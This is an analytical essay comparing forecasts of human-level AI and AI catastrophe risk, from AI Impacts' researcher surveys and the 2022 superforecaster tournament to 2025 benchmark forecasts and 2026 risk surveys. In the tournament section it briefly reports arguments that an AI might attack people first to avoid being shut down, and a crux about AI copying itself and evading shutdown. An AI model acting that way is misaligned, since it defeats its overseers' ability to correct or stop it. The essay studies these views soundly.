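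Adamczewski also pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, on the grounds that they describe nearly the same event:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun gives 2110 for full automation, six years earlier than the published date.)

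The best argument for pooling is that readers otherwise choose the number they like. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported either date, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. But the pooled date of 2073 is an awkward compromise between two contradictory answers, and few respondents would recognise it as their own view. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is.

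Whichever method one uses, a single date does not show how much researchers disagree. In the pooled analysis, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### What the wording did to the dates

AI Impacts worded its questions about dates in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. Half gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve under either wording.

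In 2023, the group with fixed probabilities put the 50% date 17 years away, and the group with fixed years put it 34 years away. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups held such different views beforehand. The earlier surveys showed the same effect. Zhang and colleagues wrote that fixed probabilities shortened the forecast wait by 57%, but that figure is a difference on a logarithmic scale, and the actual reduction is about 43%.

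Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts. Someone asked to name a year for "90% likely" may feel pushed to pick one within a lifetime, while someone asked for a probability ten years from now can write zero. AI Impacts reasonably gave the two versions equal weight, but the 2047 date depends partly on that choice.

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is even bigger, at 69 years in the 2023 survey. HLMI covers every task, and full automation covers every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, a world with HLMI should already have full automation or be very close to it.

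The questions differed in other ways too. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, those asked about full automation had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

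The 2023 respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same pace, the median one would reach human level in 19 years, by 2042. Most respondents thought progress had been speeding up, so 19 years should be an overestimate. This result fits the 2047 answer much better than the 2116 one, but the evidence is indirect, because an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

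### Why 2040 and 2047 are not like for like

It is tempting to read the two headline dates as a sign that researchers became slightly more cautious between 2013 and 2023. But the definition of HLMI changed completely:

| Survey | How much work | How well | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | Not mentioned |
| 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
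| 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do them | Not mentioned |

Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's and acknowledged that it was more demanding. Suppose a machine could do 70% of professions as well as an average worker, at twice the price. It would count as HLMI in the Oxford survey. In the later ones, it would fail on cost, on quality and on the other 30% of professions. Even a machine that outdid people at everything except restoring old violins would fail. (The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires did exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.)

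The Oxford survey also used only fixed probabilities, which produce earlier dates. The fairest comparison is therefore with the half of the 2023 respondents who got the same type of question. Their combined forecast was 17 years, which gives 2040, exactly the Oxford date. Adamczewski's tables also include their raw answers, so it's possible to compare medians with medians:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
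|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013: most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2023: every task, better and cheaper | 2028 | 2043 | 2073 |

The one remaining difference is how the surveys treated people who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom left them out, while AI Impacts entered their answers as 100 million years, which makes its medians slightly later.

In 2023, researchers gave nearly the same dates for a much harder achievement. If they took the definition seriously, they must have expected AI to be able to carry out "most professions" well before 2040.

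Respondents may not have relied on the definitions they were given. The 2019 definition was easier to meet than the 2016 one, since it left out a tenth of all tasks and didn't require machines to be cheaper than human workers. The hardest tasks should take longest, so leaving some out should have produced a noticeably earlier date. But when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the 2016 date was 2058 and the 2019 date was 2060. Researchers may have become more pessimistic in the meantime, as the 49 people who answered both surveys did. Or many people may skim the definition and give a date for "human-level AI" as they already imagine it. If so, the Oxford date and the 2023 date are more comparable than the definitions suggest.

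### Ten milestones

The 2023 survey included 39 narrower tasks. Respondents had to say when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. These are the 50% dates for ten of them:

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | by 2033 | Done in 2020 |
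| Write a history essay that gets high grades at school | 2026 | by 2033 | Done by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | by 2033 | Not yet at human speed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | by 2033 | Done in 2025 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | by 2033 | Unclear |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Partly done |
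| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | not asked | 2050 | Done in 2026 |
| Build a website that takes payments | not asked | by 2028 | Almost certainly done |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | not asked | by 2028 | Almost certainly done |
| Install the wiring in a new house | not asked | 2040 | Not done |

The 2016 dates come from the waiting times that Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors list for each task. The 2023 dates come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. "By 2033" means only that the date was within ten years of the survey.

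Zhang and colleagues count the Atari task as done in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. For the essay task, OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade in 2023 on the American school exam in US history. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, where the best student scored 90.

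The mathematics problem had to be something like a Millennium Prize problem, and AI had to solve it "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is a doubtful case because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. Patel describes a better match, a Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours. AI has not clearly met the standard for publishable theorems. It can prove results that any journal would want, but the task also includes coming up with them, and Ord's doubts apply to that part.

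The evidence for the payment website and fine-tuning (giving an existing model extra training to make it better at something in particular) is indirect. Both are well-specified software jobs, much like the week-long tasks that the best models complete in METR's tests. A leading lab could almost certainly get a model to do either within a year.

The laundry forecast is hard to judge. If Erdil's forecast for 2027 is right, a well-funded lab could perhaps automate the task within a year, which would make it already feasible by AI Impacts' definition. Even then, the 2016 forecast was about four years too early. The bestseller forecast may never have a clear outcome, since sales depend on the author's fame and the publisher's marketing as well as on the writing.

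### How good the milestone forecasts were

The researchers misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. In 2016, they expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before matching the best students at the Putnam mathematics competition, but machines matched the students first. In 2023, they still expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before one could solve a famous mathematical problem. When AI Impacts asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91) and the sciences (77), the areas in which AI has since advanced fastest.

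This matters for the HLMI dates because HLMI must be able to do every task, so its arrival depends on the hardest one. Respondents who thought the hardest tasks were mathematical probably gave dates that were too late for mathematics. Their HLMI dates could still be about right if physical work turns out to be the main obstacle, though few of them had that reason in mind.

The table makes the forecasts look slower than they were, though, because a task that AI achieves early can be scored right away, while a late one can't be counted as late until its forecast date has passed. Only three of the table's dates forecast in 2016 have passed, and AI met two of them.

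A fairer test is how much probability the researchers gave to what happened by the time it happened. As a rough guide, suppose that an unsolved task has the same chance of falling every year. If m is the number of years to the 50% date, the chance that AI does the task within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

For the Putnam, m was 33.8 years in 2016 and AI needed about 9.5, which gives a probability of 18%. For the famous mathematical problem, m was 27 years in 2023 and AI needed about three, which gives 7%. The Brier scores are 0.68 and 0.86, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. The actual forecasts were probably somewhat better than these scores suggest, because averaging many people's curves puts more weight on early dates. Both tasks are in mathematics, so the two results together provide little more evidence than one would alone.

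Anyone scoring the surveys five years ago would have reached a different verdict. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four completed milestones by January 2022, but they counted only two, Atari and poker. The shortfall was small enough to be chance, but if anything the survey respondents had been too optimistic.

### Why most milestones moved later

Grace and colleagues report that by 2023 the dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had moved later. The survey's design is a simpler explanation for this than disappointment with AI progress. AI Impacts kept tasks in the survey even if AI had already done them, and respondents could only give future dates. At least seven of the 50% dates from 2016, including those for poker, StarCraft and laundry, had passed by the time of the 2023 survey, so the new dates for those tasks had to be later, whatever AI had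 achieved.

Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2019, when forecasts for 13 of 18 tasks had moved earlier. Their question was also stricter, because it asked when somebody would achieve the task and make it public. Part of the contradiction comes from how they combined the answers. They took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that describe a person's gamma curve. For some tasks, this made the 2016 forecasts much later, which left more room for the new forecasts to be earlier. The same 2016 answers about a bestselling novel give 2049 with the original method and 2059 with theirs. For Atari, the dates are 2025 and late 2033.

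### Which respondents look closer now

None of the 50% dates for HLMI has arrived, so for now they can only be compared with what well-informed people expect today. Erdil's 50% date of 2040 for automating all work is a useful comparison because it is close to HLMI and full automation as defined in the later surveys. By this standard, the HLMI dates from the 2016 to 2022 surveys were about twenty years too late, and the 2023 date was seven years too late. The dates for full automation were between 76 and 124 years too late and look like the worst forecasts in any of these surveys.

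The Oxford respondents gave 2040 for an easier goal, so their date may be somewhat late, but it still looks closer than the dates researchers gave in 2016, 2019 and 2022. It is not clearly closer than the date from 2023, when researchers asked the same type of question also gave 2040, but for a harder goal.

That isn't strong evidence that the Oxford respondents understood AI better, because the AGI group made the pooled date earlier. The most-cited authors, who most resemble the later respondents, said 2050. That is ten years earlier than the broader samples gave before 2023, but their survey used an easier definition and a question format that encourages early dates. In 2016, asking for dates at fixed probabilities shortened the expected wait by about 29%. A rough correction for this moves the 2016 date from 2061 to the early 2050s, and the changed definition could account for the remaining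 gap of a few years.

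## The 2022 superforecaster tournament and its record on AI

The AI researchers in those surveys answered a questionnaire once, without debating their answers or being rewarded for accuracy. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to the end of October, 169 participants estimated risks to humanity, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or biology. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, where most questions were about politics or economics and resolved within two years.

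The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, had looked for existing estimates and found little beyond single authors' guesses and a conference survey in which "people had really quickly written down their forecasts" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The survey was probably the 2008 Oxford poll.

### How the tournament worked

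Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

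Team members voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. For the shorter-range forecasts, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They scored these forecasts with a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honesty.

The organisers could not award bonuses for accuracy about 2100, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, one of the ideas that Karger and colleagues had set out that March. Participants gave their own estimates and predicted the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. Those whose predictions came closest scored best.

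Karger and several co-authors had tried the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions with checkable answers. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded for being close to the truth, and a third were rewarded for predicting the answers of a group of superforecasters. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unrewarded one. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the method works when superforecasters are a good guide to the truth, and nobody knows whether they are for the year 2100. The published risk figures are in any case mainly the participants' own estimates, for which they got no direct reward.

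### The estimates for AI

The organisers counted it as a catastrophe if AI killed more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
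| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' medians rest on 88 answers and the AI experts' on only 29 or 30. (Hadshar gives the totals for the whole tournament as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, the two totals are probably the wrong way round.)

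In the 2008 poll, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction by AI were both 5%. In the tournament, both groups thought a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction. One argument raised in the teams may explain part of the gap. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort to hunt them down. This is a reason to doubt extinction, but not to expect the other 99% of the population to survive.

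Other participants replied that an AI could use many weapons, including engineered viruses and attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once. They said it might attack first to prevent people from shutting it down, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by cooling it. The doubters expected governments to regulate AI and people to keep it away from critical systems, but the worried participants expected people to hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient.

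The experts were not more pessimistic about everything. The two groups gave almost the same tiny probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record to consult. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. (Later in the interview, Karger gives these two figures as the ones for AI, which seems to be a slip.)

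Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Despite their low estimates, they would have given AI the largest share of any extra money or researchers for reducing such risks, as would the experts.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimates of future biological catastrophes. Karger points out that many of the paper's results depend on whether one uses the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. He doesn't recommend averaging the two, since both groups could be too high or both too low. Hardly anyone has tested how well people forecast very unlikely events, and the public's estimates fell enormously when the organisers changed how they asked the question.

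### Few people changed their minds

In the first stage, the median for extinction by AI was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Persuasion may explain only part of that. Public attention to AI safety was growing at the time, which Karger thinks might have reassured some experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the most worried people leave, the median can fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger suspects that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

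Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially, since each side had four months to hear the other's best arguments. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long range and overestimated how worried others were.

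The overestimate is the better evidence. Someone who sincerely believes the danger will come after 2030 should make extreme forecasts only for later dates.

The format probably hindered discussion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting a week or more for replies. One had forgotten the subject by the time a reply came. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one exchange, an expert relied on Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust "one random philosopher's beliefs".

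The reciprocal scores seem to support the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group had only five people. Both superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

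### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them were about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
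| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more each time. The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models drove all four results, so they are far from independent. Multiplying the ratios, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. Its real strength is probably much closer to that of a single question.

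Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about new technology.

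Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose fast. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extending the trend.

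The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-range questions and compared their views on the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate participants were about as worried about AI as the rest.

Karger had expected this in 2024. The organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-range forecasts. If both groups predict nearly the same thing for the next two years, what happens in those years can't show which group is right about the rest of the century.

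### What slow forecasts of AI imply about the risk

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI must also have underestimated the danger from it. Whether they did depends on why their estimates were low. For AI to cause extinction by 2100, somebody has to build a sufficiently capable system, and that system then has to kill almost everyone. These two invented forecasters both put the total risk at 0.38%:

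| | Advanced AI by 2100 | Extinction, if it arrives | Total risk | Total risk if advanced AI is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 0.475% | 0.38% | 0.475% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 3.8% |

Rapid progress in AI should raise B's estimate tenfold but barely change A's, because A already expected advanced AI and thinks humanity would almost certainly survive it.

The superforecasters seem to have been more like A. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The superforecasters also expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050. The groups differed much more over what would follow. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

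A survey after the tournament tested this more directly. Participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world to a similar degree. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate with this assumption was still lower than the experts' estimate without it.

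The rise may partly reflect the wording of the later question. As Hadshar quotes it, that question was about human extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. If respondents took the wording literally, the assumption about AI may have changed their views very little.

Still, the wrong benchmark forecasts count somewhat against the low estimates. If advanced AI comes decades before 2060, there will be more years before 2100 for something to go wrong and less time to prepare. Forecasters who gave an average probability of 9.7% to four developments that all happened may also be too confident when they call other AI developments unlikely. They could reasonably raise their 0.38% estimate a little. To raise it to 3%, they would have to change their minds about what AI would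 do once it existed, which benchmark results can't settle.

### The sceptics and the worried

A natural complaint about the tournament was that participants had too many subjects to study any of them in depth. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

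Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, neither group's median represents the views of superforecasters or experts in general.

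After eight weeks, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The organisers had participants look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their estimate. Years of progress without such a finding would reassure the worried group.

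On average, participants expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. That is a small reduction for the best crux they could find, though several surprises together might narrow the gap further, and people may be bad at predicting how they will react to news.

The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants would respond to results in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to a long war between major powers, which might speed up military investment in AI. Sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies or to real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways, and had little patience for theoretical arguments with many steps. Progress in many AI capabilities would not change either side's view much, which is the clearest sign that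 the sceptics' low estimates did not depend on expecting AI to be weak.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome within the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. They differed on timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

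The Forecasting Research Institute says it can't fully explain why the sceptics expected such a long delay after AI had overtaken people at nearly all mental work. Some of them thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. More generally, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Recent progress in AI has made the sceptics' starting point look weaker, at least for technology. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

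### Forecasts for 2025 and 2030

Epoch AI scored a group with very different views, 421 people who had predicted in a survey by the website AI Digest how AI would develop during 2025. Most had come through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. These were their median forecasts for the end of the year:

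| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

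(OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%, so some respondents had a better starting point than the table suggests.)

The benchmark forecasts were much better than the tournament's. Following AI closely probably helped the benchmark forecasters, but they also had an easier task. They forecast one year ahead, after ChatGPT's release, and had a clear upward trend to extend. The tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead and finished a month before ChatGPT came out.

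The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had known this and assumed revenue would triple, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

They also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to prove much, particularly when OpenAI decides the answers. But the largest error was on weapons, the rating most relevant to a catastrophe, because many respondents had doubted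 that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with them.

As in the tournament, people's beliefs about the more distant future predicted their accuracy poorly. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether Nick Bostrom, co-author of both Oxford surveys, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids arguments about definitions, but the result then depends on one person's opinion and willingness to state it. A yes from Bostrom would favour the experts by nine to one, while if he says no or nothing, both forecasts will score well and the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

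## Probabilities of an AI catastrophe from 2008 to 2026

Two surveys in 2026 collected estimates of the danger from AI. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

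### The estimates side by side

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 poll | Conference participants, number unknown | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | Median 5% |
| 2008 poll | Same | AI kills at least 1 billion | 2100 | None | Median 5% |
| 2012–2013 survey | All four groups (170 answers) | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | None | HLMI exists | Mean 18% |
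| 2012–2013 survey | Most-cited authors (29 answers) | Same | None | HLMI exists | Mean 8% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI researchers | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | None | HLMI exists | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI researchers | Same | None | HLMI exists | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 559 AI researchers | Same | None | HLMI exists | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | Same | None | HLMI exists | Median 5%, mean 9% |
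| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Same | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | Median 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Same | 2100 | None | Median 12% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
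| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |

The estimates range from 0.38% to 34%, but many are for different events. Only three are unconditional estimates of extinction by AI before 2100: 5% in 2008, and 3% and 0.38% in the tournament.

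Estimates for a disaster that kills about a tenth of humanity can be compared over a longer period, because the 2008 poll asked about a billion deaths, roughly 15% of the world's population at the time. The poll's 5% lies between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% in 2022, and also between the two figures from the 2026 panel. So the conference-goers of 2008, most of whom probably had no expertise in AI, gave an estimate that would be unremarkable today. This doesn't show that the estimate was accurate, since the later groups may be wrong too.

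Asking respondents to assume that HLMI exists can greatly change their answers. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of HLMI by 2100 and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone soon after it arrived. That person would have answered 5% in 2008 and 10% in the surveys where respondents were to assume HLMI.

### Researchers' estimates over ten years

The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 18% in 2012–2013, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. AGI conference attendees raised the 2012–2013 mean, so the drop doesn't show that AI researchers became half as worried. The most-cited authors in that survey, who most resemble the respondents of 2023, gave a mean of 8%. Only 29 of them answered, so that figure could easily have been a few points higher or lower and is practically the same as 9%.

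The later medians of 5% have nothing to match them in the earlier survey, because Müller and Bostrom published only means for this question.

The estimates didn't rise when the definition of HLMI became more demanding, even though a more capable machine ought to be more dangerous. This may be another sign that many respondents skimmed the definition.

Although researchers expected HLMI much sooner in 2023 than in 2022, the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, so the mean fell largely because fewer researchers gave high answers.

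Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. When asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave it at least a 10% chance.

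### The surveys of 2026

The summit attendees' median of 25% is the highest in the table, as expected of people who chose to work on these risks. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more.

The question did not mention AI, and it included permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future. Respondents interpreted this differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Someone who answered 25%, but thought only a quarter of such futures involved extinction, would put the risk of extinction at about 6%, close to the 2008 median.

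Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in the dates they expected therefore account for about 6% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in their risk estimates.

The expert panel's answers allow a closer comparison with the tournament, because the organisers used almost the same definition of a catastrophe:

| AI experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
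|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026, slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026, rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is no more than a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A consistent expert's estimate without either assumption should lie between their estimates for the two scenarios, and so below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The 2022 experts were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone became less worried, but it doesn't support the idea that four years of rapid progress made experts in general think a catastrophe by 2100 was more likely.

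If progress is faster, the panel's estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

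The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, defined as AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%, so superforecasters are not sceptical of every kind of harm from AI. Respondents most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from mistakes by AI in critical infrastructure.

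Experts who assumed that such an event would happen gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives about 15%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate.

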